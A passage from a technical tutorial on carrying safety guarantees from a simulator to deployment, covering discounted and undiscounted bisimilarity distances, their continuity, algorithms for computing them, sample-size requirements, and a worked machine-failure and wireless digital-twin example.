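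Comparing the environments less often can lower the bound. Suppose a mission lasts 1,000 steps on average, and the engineer treats each block of 100 steps as a single step. The restarting machine may trip and recover within a block, so the probability that the two environments are in different states at the end of the block is only about 0.001. The average cost within the block also differs by about 0.001. The tight bound falls from 50% to about 1% when applied to whole blocks. For permanent failures it stays at about 50%, as it should. However, the engineer has to know how both systems behave over 100 steps, which is harder to establish than how they behave over one.

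If the system will run for a fixed number of steps $H$, then $\gamma = 1 - 1/H$ is still a reasonable choice, but the limit on discounted cost must be converted to a limit on undiscounted cost. Each of the first $H$ steps has a weight of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, so the undiscounted cost over those steps is at most the discounted cost divided by $\gamma^{H-1}$. With this $\gamma$, the conversion raises the limit by a factor of less than 2.72. A discounted cost of at most 1 at $\gamma = 0.999$ therefore guarantees at most 2.72 failed steps in the first 1,000. If costs arrive at a steady rate, no other $\gamma$ gives a tighter limit.

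### When a fixed number of steps is better

Using a finite horizon from the start is usually simpler than applying the correction, particularly if the mission has a known length or the guarantee is about the probability of failure.

A finite horizon is also safer when the risk increases with age. Suppose a part never wears out in the simulator but always breaks at step 900 in deployment. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap in discounted cost is only 0.012% of the maximum, because steps that late have almost no weight. Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, the gap in failure probability is 100 percentage points.

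The two approaches are closely related. Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025) study a distance between *labelled Markov chains*, which are Markov chains whose states carry labels such as "safe" or "failed", and show that it is a discounted sum of total variation distances over finite horizons. The table's figures for permanent failure have the same structure. The probability of failing within $t$ steps is $1 - 0.999^t$, and averaging this over all $t$ with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ gives 9% at $\gamma = 0.99$. A single discounted figure therefore combines the results for short and long missions. Plotting the finite-horizon bound against $H$ takes little extra work and shows a reviewer when the bound stops being informative.

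If a system has no planned end, but regular inspections can detect every failure and return the system to its starting state, the interval between inspections can serve as the horizon. The guarantee then applies to each interval, and the probability of failure over $n$ intervals is at most $n$ times the limit for one interval.

### A distance with no discount factor

Some guarantees are about all future time, such as a guarantee that a system never leaves its safe states. The bisimilarity distance from the theory of concurrent processes is meant for these. It compares states of labelled Markov chains, so the policy has to be fixed, and the labels take the place of costs:

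$$d(s,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the labels of } s \text{ and } s' \text{ differ,} \\ \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\left[d(X,Y)\right] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the next states. Without a discount factor, these equations can have many solutions. For two machines that never fail, the equation is just $d = d$, which any number satisfies. The definition takes the smallest solution, in this case 0.

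*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. When the two systems run side by side under a coupling, there is some probability that they *ever* reach states with different labels at the same time. The distance is the lowest such probability over all couplings.

For the original machine, the best coupling is again the shared random number, which makes only the deployed machine fail in two out of every three failures. The labels therefore differ at some point with probability $0.002/0.003$, so the distance is 0.667. In general, for two rates $p$ and $p'$, it is

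$$d = \frac{|p - p'|}{\max(p, p')}.$$

An error of 0.002 per step gives a distance of 0.667 here but would give only 0.004 if the rates were 0.500 and 0.502. With no time limit, the distance depends on the relative error rather than the absolute error.

A small distance protects a very wide range of guarantees. The distance is the largest difference in any formula's value between the two states, where the formulas come from the *quantitative mu-calculus*, a logic that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. According to *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025), these formulas can express reaching a failure at any time, staying safe forever, and any *omega-regular* property. An omega-regular property is a pattern in an endless run that a finite automaton can check, such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a shutdown". If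 the distance is 0.05, the probability of each of these events differs by at most 0.05 between the two states.

This breadth makes the distance a pessimistic estimate for any single property. Both original machines eventually fail with probability 1, so their probabilities of ever failing don't differ. The largest difference in the probability of any event is 0.385, for failure within about 549 steps. The distance is higher, at 0.667, because it also covers formulas that aren't probabilities of events, such as one that subtracts a fixed amount at every step.

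Choosing a policy that makes this distance small is much harder than computing the distance for a given policy. *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Kiefer and Tang, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether there is a policy, possibly one that remembers the past, that brings the distance below a given threshold.

### Why the distance can jump from 0 to 1

Because transition probabilities are usually estimates, engineers need a distance that changes little when the probabilities change little. In 2014, Jaeger, Mao and colleagues showed in *Continuity properties of distances for Markov processes* that the undiscounted bisimilarity distance doesn't have this property. They identified two desirable kinds of continuity for a distance between processes, and none of the natural candidates they examined had both.

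The 2025 paper by Fatmi and colleagues uses coins to illustrate the problem. In the first example, a fair coin is tossed until it lands on tails, and so is a coin that lands on tails with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. The distance between the two processes is $\varepsilon/(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$, which goes smoothly to 0 as the bias disappears, because the tossing soon stops and leaves few tosses on which the results could differ.

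In the second example, one coin always shows heads. The other lands on tails with probability $\varepsilon$ on each toss and stays there once it does. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the coins are identical and the distance is 0. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the second coin eventually shows tails and the distance is 1. This is the same case as the machine that never fails in testing but fails with a small probability in deployment.

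The third example compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one. Both are tossed forever, and both can show heads or tails at any time. The distance is again 1, however small the bias. To see why, add a point for each tails and subtract one for each heads. The fair coin's score swings without limit in both directions, while the biased coin's score goes to infinity. An observer with unlimited time could therefore tell the coins apart with certainty.

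Jaeger and colleagues found that discounting removes the discontinuity. For the endlessly tossed coins, the discounted distance is $\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon}$, the same formula as for the machine at the start of this section. This distance goes to 0 if we fix $\gamma$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink, but it goes to 1 if we fix $\varepsilon$ and let $\gamma$ approach 1. A discounted distance can therefore be continuous and still be extremely sensitive to small errors when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

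Fatmi and colleagues prove that a small change in the probabilities can make the distance jump up but not down. Upward jumps are the dangerous ones for safety, because an engineer may compute a small distance for a model with estimated probabilities when a very similar model has a distance of 1.

### Robust bisimilarity

Two states are *robustly bisimilar* if two copies of the system, one started in each state, can be coupled so that they reach the same state with probability 1 and their labels never differ. Ordinary bisimilarity requires only that the labels never differ. Once the copies meet, they can stay together, so any error in the model affects both equally. If they only stay in similar but separate states, a small error can affect one and not the other, and with unlimited time it will usually make their labels differ.

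The first pair of coins passes this test because both processes end in the same "tails" state. The other two pairs fail because the copies never meet. Fatmi and colleagues proved in 2025 that robust bisimilarity is enough for the distance to be continuous. Two robustly bisimilar copies are very likely to meet within a finite number of steps, and a small enough error barely changes the probability of anything that happens within that time.

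Their 2026 paper proves the converse, that if two states are bisimilar but not robustly so, their distance is discontinuous. To show this, Fatmi and colleagues move a tiny amount of probability from one of each state's transitions to a state with a different label, using a different amount for each state. Copies that could previously stay in similar but separate states forever now eventually reach states with different labels.

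The paper also covers states that aren't bisimilar. If their distance is $d$, the copies must reach different labels with probability at least $d$, so they can meet with probability at most $1-d$. The distance is continuous exactly when some coupling achieves this maximum, which means that a run must end in either a disagreement or a meeting with probability 1.

This requirement is strict when the two copies are in different environments. If the engineer models test and deployment with separate states, the copies can never meet, and every distance below 1 is discontinuous. In the original machine example, the distance is 0.667, and both machines fail together with probability 0.333. Suppose a technician then repairs the deployed machine with probability one in a million per step but never repairs the tested one. The labels will eventually differ, so the distance jumps to 1. The engineer can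 prevent the jump by using a single "failed" state for both environments, but only with good reason to believe that failed machines behave identically in both, for example because the operator scraps them.

A shared final state has the same effect as discounting. If an operator retires both machines with probability 0.01 before each step, the undiscounted distance between a machine that never fails and one that fails with probability 0.001 is 9%, the same as with $\gamma = 0.99$.

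Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for continuity. It first marks every pair of states that is bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar. It then marks any other pair for which every optimal coupling can lead to a marked pair at the next step, and repeats this step until it finds no more pairs to mark. The distance is continuous for exactly the pairs that remain unmarked.

They ran the test on standard verification models. In a 143-state model of a data-transmission protocol, the distance was continuous for only 22.9% of pairs, while in a 57-state model of oscillators it was continuous for 94.6%. Excluding pairs at distance 1, which are always continuous because the distance can't go any higher, lowers these figures to 4.2% and 82.2%. The result also depends on what the labels record. With labels for a different property, only 9.9% of pairs in the 143-state model were continuous.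 Many other models had no discontinuous pairs. All these comparisons are between states of the same model, so they don't show how often a comparison of a simulator with reality would be fragile.

The difference matters because verification tools merge bisimilar states to save time. In a larger version of the protocol model, with 5,192 states, Fatmi and colleagues found that merging leaves 16 states under ordinary bisimilarity and 2,765 under robust bisimilarity. Most of the reduction under ordinary bisimilarity therefore depended on the probabilities being exactly right.

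The continuity test gives only a yes or no answer, and a "no" doesn't show how far the distance could jump. Fatmi and colleagues leave bounding the jump to future work.

### When only the probabilities differ

A particular guarantee may still carry over without discounting even if the bisimilarity distance is discontinuous. Suppose both environments allow exactly the same transitions, so that a probability is zero in one only if it is zero in the other. Solan proves that the undiscounted value then changes continuously with the probabilities. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, turns this into a number. Let $\rho$ be the largest relative difference, so that each transition probability is at most $1+\rho$ times its counterpart in the other environment. For an environment with $n$ states, the gap is at most

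$$(1+\rho)^{2n} - 1.$$

This limits the difference in the probability of any omega-regular property. It also limits the difference in discounted cost, as a share of the maximum, at every discount factor.

The machine shows why the discount factor drops out. With a failure rate of $p$, its share of the maximum cost is

$$\frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma) + \gamma p}.$$

If $p$ rises by 1%, the numerator rises by 1% and the denominator by at most 1%, so the share rises by at most 1%, whatever $\gamma$ is. In a larger system, the share of time spent in each state is also a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, with nonnegative coefficients and degree at most $n$. Each polynomial therefore changes by a factor of at most $(1+\rho)^n$, and their ratio by a factor of at most $(1+\rho)^{2n}$.

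Suppose the failure rates are 0.00100 and 0.00101. Then $\rho = 0.01$ and Chatterjee's bound is 4.1% for missions of any length, while the tight simulation bound is 91% for missions averaging a million steps. But for the original rates of 0.001 and 0.003, $\rho$ is 2 and Chatterjee's bound is 8,000%. If the tested machine never fails, $\rho$ is infinite and there is no bound.

Chatterjee's bound depends on the number of states instead of the effective horizon, which makes it weak for large systems. With 100 states and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is 632%. To lower it to 10%, every probability would have to be correct to within about 0.05% of its value. Chatterjee uses a random walk to show that some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable. The walk starts in the middle of a line, $n$ steps from either end, and moves left or right with equal probability. If the probability of moving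 left increases by a small $\varepsilon$, the probability of reaching the left end first increases from $\tfrac12$ to about $\tfrac12 + n\varepsilon$. With $n = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the increase is 5 percentage points, while the bound allows 50.

The bound applies to one property at a time, so these results are consistent with the third coin example, where both coins allow the same transitions and the distance still jumps to 1. A more complex property may require extra memory in the state, which increases $n$ and weakens the bound. The running score of heads and tails has no upper limit, so no finite number of states can track it. The bisimilarity distance covers all of these properties at once, and no single bound holds for all of them. An engineer who needs a specific guarantee should therefore bound that guarantee directly.

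Chatterjee argues that the assumption of equal transitions is often realistic, because designers typically know which variables can change in a given state and are unsure only of the probabilities. This is plausible for a communication protocol, but harder to defend in a safety case, where the main worry is often a failure that the designers never thought of and so left out of the simulator. Adding a small failure probability to every simulated state would satisfy the assumption. But if those failures are permanent, the simulated system would eventually fail with probability 1, so there would be no guarantee of permanent safety to carry over.

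### Long-run average cost

Using the average cost per step over an unlimited run also avoids a discount factor. For a fixed policy, this average is the limit of $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted cost as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so Chatterjee's bound applies to it when the two environments have the same states and allow the same transitions.

Designing a bisimulation metric for average cost remains an open problem. Tao and colleagues call the reliance on discounting the main limitation of their metric, since most of their bounds divide by $1-\gamma$ and become infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Rescaling sometimes helps. For the restarting machine, multiplying the on-policy distance by $1-\gamma$ gives the correct 0.1% in that limit. But the usual proof that iteration converges to the distance fails without discounting.

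Average cost is a natural measure for throughput or availability, where one bad hour matters little over several years. It is a poor measure of rare disasters. If a vehicle has a fatal crash once in ten million steps, with a cost of 1 per crash, and resumes driving one step later, its average cost is 0.0000001.

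## Computing the distance, and estimating it from samples

The machine has only four pairs of states, so we could solve for its distances by hand. With 1,000 states on each side there are a million pairs, and each distance depends on many of the others. A computer can still find the distances if both models are known, but an engineer who doesn't know the deployment probabilities has to estimate them first, and collecting the data usually costs far more than the computing.

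### Fixed-point iteration

The simplest method is the iteration from zero described earlier. For costs between 0 and 1, its error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 takes about 460 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6,900 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Part of the increase comes from the maximum distance rising from 100 to 1,000, but even an error of 1% of the maximum takes 4,600 rounds at $\gamma = 0.999$.

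That method approaches the distances from below, so starting with every distance at the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is safer. Each round then lowers the estimates, but never below their true values, so the engineer can stop at any time and still have a valid upper bound. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is the same.

Each round solves one transport problem for every pair of states and every action. Tao, Xu and You (2025) estimate in *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* that a round takes about $|A||S|^4 \log|S|$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. This is somewhat optimistic because it assumes $|S|^2\log|S|$ operations per problem, and exact transport solvers usually need closer to $|S|^3\log|S|$. Computing distances only for matching states doesn't reduce the work,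 because the transport problems use the distances between all the other pairs.

With 1,000 states on each side and five actions, each round requires solving 5 million transport problems. At one millisecond per problem, 460 rounds would take about 27 days. The number of actions can be an even bigger obstacle. Tao and colleagues describe a standard power-control problem in which $B$ base stations serve $U$ users over $F$ frequency bands at $L$ power levels, with $BU(F+1)$ states and $BL^F$ actions. With 10 stations, 20 users, 10 bands and 8 levels, there are 2,200 states and more than 10 billion actions.

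Their remedy is to replace the Wasserstein distance with total variation, which needs about $|A||S|^2$ operations and no repeated rounds. This gives the looser bound we saw earlier for environments with the same states, which is 19.8 for the machine instead of 13.89.

### Linear programs and searches over couplings

For a fixed policy, the distances also solve a linear program. The program maximises the sum of the distances, subject to the constraint that for every pair of states and every coupling, the distance is at most the immediate difference in cost plus $\gamma$ times the average distance after one step. Chen, van Breugel and Worrell used a program of this kind in 2012 to prove that a computer can find the exact distances in a finite Markov chain in polynomial time.

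The proof does not lead to a fast algorithm. The number of constraints in the linear program can grow exponentially with the number of states, as Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2017) point out in *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances*. The ellipsoid method can still solve it without listing every constraint. It only has to find one that the current guess violates, which it can do by solving a transport problem for each pair of states. But the ellipsoid method is known to be slow in practice. Bacci and colleagues found a linear program with only polynomially many constraints for chains that spend a random length of time in each state. Ordinary solvers can handle this program, but even they were too slow on small models.

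Searching over couplings directly worked better. The search starts with any coupling for each pair of states and computes the expected discounted difference in cost when the two chains run under these couplings. This difference is an upper bound on the distance. The algorithm then uses the current bounds to look for a pair whose coupling it can improve, changes that coupling, and recomputes the bounds. When no change helps, the bound equals the distance. This is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, with couplings in place of actions.

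If the search starts with the tested and deployed machines failing independently, the bound on the distance is 24.8. A single improvement replaces the independent draws with the shared random number and lowers the bound to 13.89, which is the exact distance.

The search is "on the fly" because it explores only the pairs of states that the two chains can reach from the starting pair. On randomly generated chains, Bacci and colleagues found it orders of magnitude faster than iteration and linear programming. The search also suits safety work because it returns a valid bound even if interrupted.

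### The metric as transport between whole runs

The metric can also be defined by a search over couplings of two Markov chains that run side by side forever. Each coupling gives an expected total of the discounted differences between the chains' costs at each step. Calo and colleagues show that the smallest such total, over all permitted couplings, is exactly the bisimulation distance. The distance between two environments under a fixed policy is therefore an optimal transport distance between their entire histories.

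A permitted coupling must be *bicausal*, which means that neither chain's next step may depend on the other chain's future. Suppose half of a supplier's parts have a hidden defect and always break at step 10, while the rest never break. In the simulator, all parts are alike, and each breaks at step 10 with probability one half. A coupling that could use future outcomes would pair every defective part with a simulated part that is going to break, and the distance would be zero. A bicausal coupling can't do this, so the paired parts have different outcomes half the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance is 45.2, although the true gap in expected cost is zero. Hidden differences between individual units can therefore make the metric greatly overstate the gap.

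Restricting the problem to bicausal couplings makes it much easier to solve. Calo and colleagues use an earlier result by Moulos that an optimal bicausal coupling can be memoryless, meaning that how it pairs the next states depends only on the current pair. Finding the best coupling therefore means solving an MDP whose states are pairs of states and whose actions are ways of pairing the next states. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this restriction as the structure that ordinary couplings of trajectories lack.

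Calo and colleagues then turn the problem into a linear program of manageable size. Its unknown is an *occupancy coupling*, $\mu(xy, x'y')$, the discounted share of time that the joint process spends moving from the pair $(x,y)$ to the pair $(x',y')$. The distance is a linear function of these shares:

$$d(x_0,y_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{xy,\,x'y'} \mu(xy,x'y')\,|c(x)-\hat c(y)|$$

The shares have to satisfy three sets of linear conditions. The first requires the flow out of each pair to equal the discounted flow into it, plus a contribution if the process starts there. The second and third require the tested chain and the deployed chain, respectively, to move from every pair with their own transition probabilities. Any shares that meet these conditions correspond to a real coupling. The program is finite, but for two chains with 100 states each it has 100 million variables.

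### Sinkhorn Value Iteration

General-purpose solvers struggle with programs of that size, so Calo and colleagues adapt Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast approximate method for ordinary transport problems. Sinkhorn's algorithm meets two sets of conditions by enforcing one, then the other, and repeating. *Sinkhorn Value Iteration* does this for couplings between chains:

1. Start with the two chains moving independently.
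2. Estimate the cost $Q$ of each joint move: the present difference in cost, plus the discounted cost of continuing from the new pair. The estimate uses a smoothed version of the minimum, which is easier to compute than an exact one.
3. Multiply the probability of each joint move by $e^{-\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so that cheap pairings become more likely.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that the tested chain moves correctly. The deployed chain's probabilities may now be slightly wrong.
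5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, but rescale for the deployed chain, and keep alternating.
6. Average the occupancy couplings from all rounds, repair the result so that both chains move correctly, and compute its cost exactly.

The repair in the last step matters for safety because it produces a valid coupling, so the computed distance can't be below the true distance, however early the algorithm stops.

The paper's guarantee is that the answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the distance after

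$$K \ge \frac{324 \log(|X||Y|)}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of states and costs differ by at most 1. For the machine at $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 would take 4.5 trillion rounds, compared with 460 for plain iteration. The guarantee also assumes that step 2 reaches an exact solution each time, which would take unlimited updates.

The method does much better in practice. In a small navigation task with $\gamma = 0.95$, a single update in step 2 worked about as well as many. On randomly generated chains, Calo and colleagues measured running times up to ten times shorter than those of two earlier methods. They attribute most of the speedup to keeping the coupling from one round to the next instead of recomputing it, and the older methods became competitive when modified to keep it too. With a large step size, progress was fast at first but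 then stalled, and shrinking the step size over time gave the best results.

All of these methods take roughly $n^4$ operations per round for chains with $n$ states. In a sparse model, where each state leads to at most $k$ others, a round takes about $n^2k^2$ operations. For 1,000 states with ten successors each, that is 100 million operations instead of a trillion.

### Choices turn the problem into a game

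If the policy isn't fixed, the distance takes a maximum over actions as well as a minimum over couplings. This can be seen as a game in which one player chooses actions to drive the systems apart and the other chooses couplings to keep them together. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for systems with labels in place of costs, the distance is the value of such a game, called a *simple stochastic game*, in which two players and chance move a token around a graph.

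In one example, two gamblers each either pick a team outright or toss a coin to decide. One coin is fair and the other is slightly biased. If the first player has one gambler pick a team, the second player has the other gambler pick the same team, and the results are the same. If the first player chooses a coin toss, the second player's best reply is also a toss. A good coupling of the two tosses makes their results differ one time in a hundred, so the distance is 0.01.

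With discounting, a computer can still find the distance in polynomial time. Without it, deciding whether the distance is below a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, meaning that a "yes" and a "no" both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm for this was known in 2021. Bacci and colleagues use policy iteration, with an added check that stops it from settling on a wrong answer. They need the check because standard policy iteration assumes that the game is certain to end, and without discounting the two systems may run forever without disagreeing. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but on random examples it was faster than a polynomial-time method for the discounted distance.

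The extra work provides a guarantee for systems with open choices. For any omega-regular property, such as ever reaching a failure, the undiscounted distance limits how much the highest and lowest probabilities over all choices can differ between the two systems.

### Comparing only what an observer can see

A less pessimistic distance is the total variation distance between the two distributions over entire runs of labels. It ignores hidden states, so it would be zero for the defective parts. It also bounds the difference in the probability of any event defined on the labels.

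This distance is much harder to compute, even when the models involve no choices. Kiefer proved in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether it exceeds a given threshold. Algorithms can approximate it to any accuracy, but Kiefer showed that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. The undiscounted bisimilarity distance is an upper bound that algorithms can compute in polynomial time. An engineer who cares about only one property, such as failure within 1,000 steps, can avoid the problem by computing that property's probability in each model.

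### How large a model fits on a laptop

The experiments that Fatmi and colleagues ran for their continuity test also give a sense of scale. They computed undiscounted distances between all pairs of states by policy iteration, on a MacBook with an M1 chip and 16 GB of memory:

| Model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Data-transmission protocol | 89 | 17 s |
| Data-transmission protocol | 116 | 59 s |
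| Data-transmission protocol | 143 | 156 s |
| Data-transmission protocol, labels for another property | 143 | 20 s |
| Leader election | 147 | 1 s |
| Haddad–Monmege benchmark | 41 | 312 s |

The number of states predicts running time poorly. The 41-state model took longest, while the largest took a second. Within the protocol family, a model with 1.6 times as many states took nine times as long. If that trend continued, a 1,000-state model would take about two weeks, but the laptop would run out of memory first, and memory limited the size of these models.

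This is still a large improvement. Bacci and colleagues report that an earlier approach, which expressed the problem as a formula about real numbers and gave it to a general solver, took about 66 hours for chains with 82 states. But no exact method can handle a simulator whose state includes a camera image or a dozen continuous readings. For these simulators, engineers have to merge states, accept a looser distance or learn an approximation.

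Tao and colleagues extend their bound on the error from merging states, so that it covers distances as well as values. Merging states in both environments doubles the possible error to $2\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is again the largest distance from a state to its representative. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a $\sigma$ of 0.01 can change the distance by up to 2, compared with up to 6 under the older analysis. But $\sigma$ is itself a bisimulation distance, so the engineer needs some other way to bound it.

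### How many samples the distance needs

So far the engineer has known both sets of probabilities. For a real system, the usual approach is to try each action in each state $K$ times, record where the system goes and use the observed frequencies as probabilities. Tao and colleagues give a formula for $K$. For costs between 0 and 1, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the distance with confidence $1-\alpha$ requires

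$$K \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}\right) \frac{\gamma^2 |S|^2}{2\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}$$

samples for every state and action, in both environments. For the machine, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 out of 100 and 95% confidence, this comes to 723 million samples. If a step lasts an hour, that is about 82,000 years of operation in each state.

The number is so large because the total variation bound multiplies each environment's error in transition probabilities by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900. The triangle inequality adds the results for the two environments, so every probability must be correct to within 0.00005 to keep the total below 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an observed frequency is far from the true probability, gives the number of samples needed for that precision. An engineer who can read the test probabilities from the simulator's code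 can allow twice the error in deployment, which lowers the requirement to 181 million samples.

The proof has a gap, however. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to one probability at a time, but the theorem is about the largest error over all pairs of states, so all the estimates have to be accurate at once. With 20 states and 5 actions in each of two environments, there are 4,000 probabilities to estimate. If each estimate had a 5% chance of being too far off, we could expect up to 200 bad ones. The standard fix, a union bound, is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of estimates. For the machine, with one failure probability and one recovery probability in each environment, this raises $K$ from 723 million to 995 million. For the 4,000 probabilities, it multiplies $K$ by about 3.2.

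The factor $|S|^2$ is avoidable. It comes from limiting each probability separately and adding up the errors. Total variation is also the largest error in the probability of any *set* of next states, and there are $2^{|S|}$ such sets. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them shows that

$$K \ge \frac{|S|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

samples keep the total variation error for one state and action below $t$. This grows with $|S|$, not its square. For 1,000 states it requires almost 4,000 times fewer samples than limiting each probability separately. It doesn't help the machine, which has only two states, and the powers of the effective horizon remain.

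In *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) estimate the distance between Markov chains without building a transition model. They solve a new linear program for the distance by making small adjustments after each sampled transition, and they prove bounds on how many samples this takes. The method still has to observe the transitions that affect the distance.

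### Estimating the failure rate directly

The machine's deployment cost depends on a single unknown number, its failure rate. Near a rate of 0.003, an error of 0.00017 in the rate changes the cost by about 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 64 million for that precision, 11 times smaller than the sample size from the distance formula. But the inequality allows for the most variable case, an event that happens half the time, and failures are rare. The engineer needs only about 400,000 working steps if the calculation uses the variability of a rare event, and the machine would fail around 1,200 times during those steps.

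An engineer can also observe whole missions instead of estimating the failure rate. If a mission ends with probability 0.01 at each step, the discounted cost is 100 times the probability that the machine has failed by the end of the mission. Estimating that probability to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 missions, or 1.8 million steps.

| What the engineer estimates in deployment | Real steps for an error of 1 |
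|---|---|
| Distance, by the published formula | 723 million in each state |
| Distance, corrected to cover all estimates at once | 995 million in each state |
| Failure rate, by Hoeffding's inequality | 64 million |
| Outcome of whole missions, by Hoeffding's inequality | 1.8 million |
| Failure rate, allowing for its rarity | about 400,000 |

The figure for whole missions would be the same for a system with a million states, because it depends only on the range of the outcome. For one fixed policy, then, estimating the distance from samples takes far more data than measuring the outcome directly.

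One possible advantage of the distance is that it uses transition estimates for every action, which cover any policy, including ones that don't exist yet. Direct measurement covers only the policy that ran. Both methods carry real-world risk. Watching missions means deploying the policy before anyone knows that it is safe, and the formula for the distance requires putting the real system into every state and trying every action there, including the harmful ones.

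### A digital twin of a wireless network

For example, engineers have tried to apply this to wireless networks. A *digital twin* is a simulated copy of a particular real system, built from its data. Tao and colleagues wanted to know whether a twin is good enough to train a controller in before the controller runs the real network.

The test case is a 5G network divided into three "slices", for mobile broadband, large numbers of connected devices, and services that need very fast responses. Each slice uses its own mix of radio, computing and storage capacity. Requests arrive at random, and the controller decides how many to admit from each slice. The rest wait in a queue until they are admitted or expire. The state is the numbers of waiting requests and running services, and the reward is the expected profit from accepted requests.

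The theoretical part is the regret bound already given for the generalised metric, with total variation in place of the Wasserstein distance. The bound is $\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ times a one-step discrepancy. When rewards differ by at most 1, this discrepancy is the maximum, over all states and actions, of the difference in reward plus $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the total variation distance.

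The empirical estimator replaces the true probabilities with frequencies from $K$ samples of each state and action. In the paper's formula for $K$, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the one-step discrepancy. The formula has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator where the later formula has $(1-\gamma)^4$, which makes the required number of samples look much smaller. It gives only 72,000 for the machine, but the bound multiplies the error in the discrepancy by 20,000, so getting the *regret bound* to within 1 would take 29 trillion samples. The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to one probability at a time, so it needs the same correction as before.

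A network has far more states than the machine, about 1.8 million if each slice could hold up to 10 waiting requests and 10 running services. Even at $\gamma = 0.9$, estimating the discrepancy to within a tenth of its range would take about 470 trillion samples per state and action by the paper's formula.

In the experiments, a simulation with accurate settings stood in for the real network, and the twins had errors in their profits or in their arrival and service rates. Tao and colleagues trained a controller in each twin, ran it in the accurate simulation and compared its long-run average reward with that of a controller trained there directly. They did this hundreds of times. The largest loss of reward rose almost in proportion to the error in rewards and, in a separate set of runs, to the total variation distance.

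That is useful evidence that a smaller discrepancy makes for a better twin, but it doesn't test the bound. Tao and colleagues combined the multipliers into unspecified constants and compared only the shape of the relationship, so there is no computed bound to compare with the measured loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 1% of the range would give a bound of 200, twice the maximum possible loss. They also measured total variation at only a few representative states, because there were too many states to check them all. The maximum over a few states can be lower than the true maximum, so a bound that uses it may be too low.

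### Dangerous states are the hardest to sample

A small sample can make the estimated distance between two environments too high or too low. Suppose an action leads to the same 10,000 equally likely next states in both environments, and an engineer takes 100 samples from each. The two sets of samples will have about one state in common. The estimated total variation distance will therefore be about 0.99 even though the true distance is 0, and this overestimate leads to unnecessary caution.

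When failures are rare, the estimated distance can instead be too small. If the engineer watches 100 working steps of the tested machine and 100 of the deployed one, there is a 67% chance that neither fails. The observed frequencies are then identical, so the estimated distance is 0, even though the true gap in cost is 13.89.

Larger systems make this worse, because a good policy avoids dangerous states. If a vehicle meets black ice once in 10,000 steps, collecting 1,000 samples of its behaviour on ice takes 10 million steps of normal driving. An engineer can start every simulator run on ice, but in reality someone would have to drive there on purpose, and a crash may end the experiment after one sample. Real data are therefore scarcest in the states where simulator errors matter most. The worst-state bounds take a maximum over all states, so the least-sampled state determines how reliable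 they are.

A sound calculation gives every unsampled state and action the maximum total variation distance of 1. Tao and colleagues instead left such states out in their later test on a real network. Using the maximum distance makes a worst-state bound vacuous, but a bound that accounts for how often the policy visits each state may still be informative.

The engineer then has to show that the policy rarely reaches the unsampled states. For missions that average 100 steps, 300 independent missions with no visits to those states give 95% confidence that the chance of a visit is at most 1% per mission. Those states can then add at most 1 to the discounted cost, whatever happens in them. The engineer has to run the 300 missions in the deployment environment, with the policy that will run there. A policy that takes different routes would need its own set of missions.

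## From a distance to a decision to deploy

An engineer who has a bound on the gap can use it to decide whether to deploy. The rule is to add the bound to the tested cost and deploy only if the total stays within the limit:

$$\text{tested cost} + \text{bound on the gap} \le \text{limit}$$

If the bound is valid, a policy that passes is safe in deployment, but one that fails may also be safe, because the bound may be much larger than the gap.

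The machine's true discounted cost in deployment is 22.90, so no valid bound could have met its original limit of 10. Suppose instead that the operator accepts a discounted cost of up to 25. The right decision is then to deploy.

| Method | Bound on the gap | Tested cost plus bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic simulation lemma | 19.8 | 28.8 | Refuse |
| Average over the states visited in the simulator | 18.0 | 27.0 | Refuse |
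| Tight simulation lemma | 16.5 | 25.5 | Refuse |
| On-policy bisimulation distance, checked for every failure rate up to 0.003 | 14.0 | 23.0 | Deploy |
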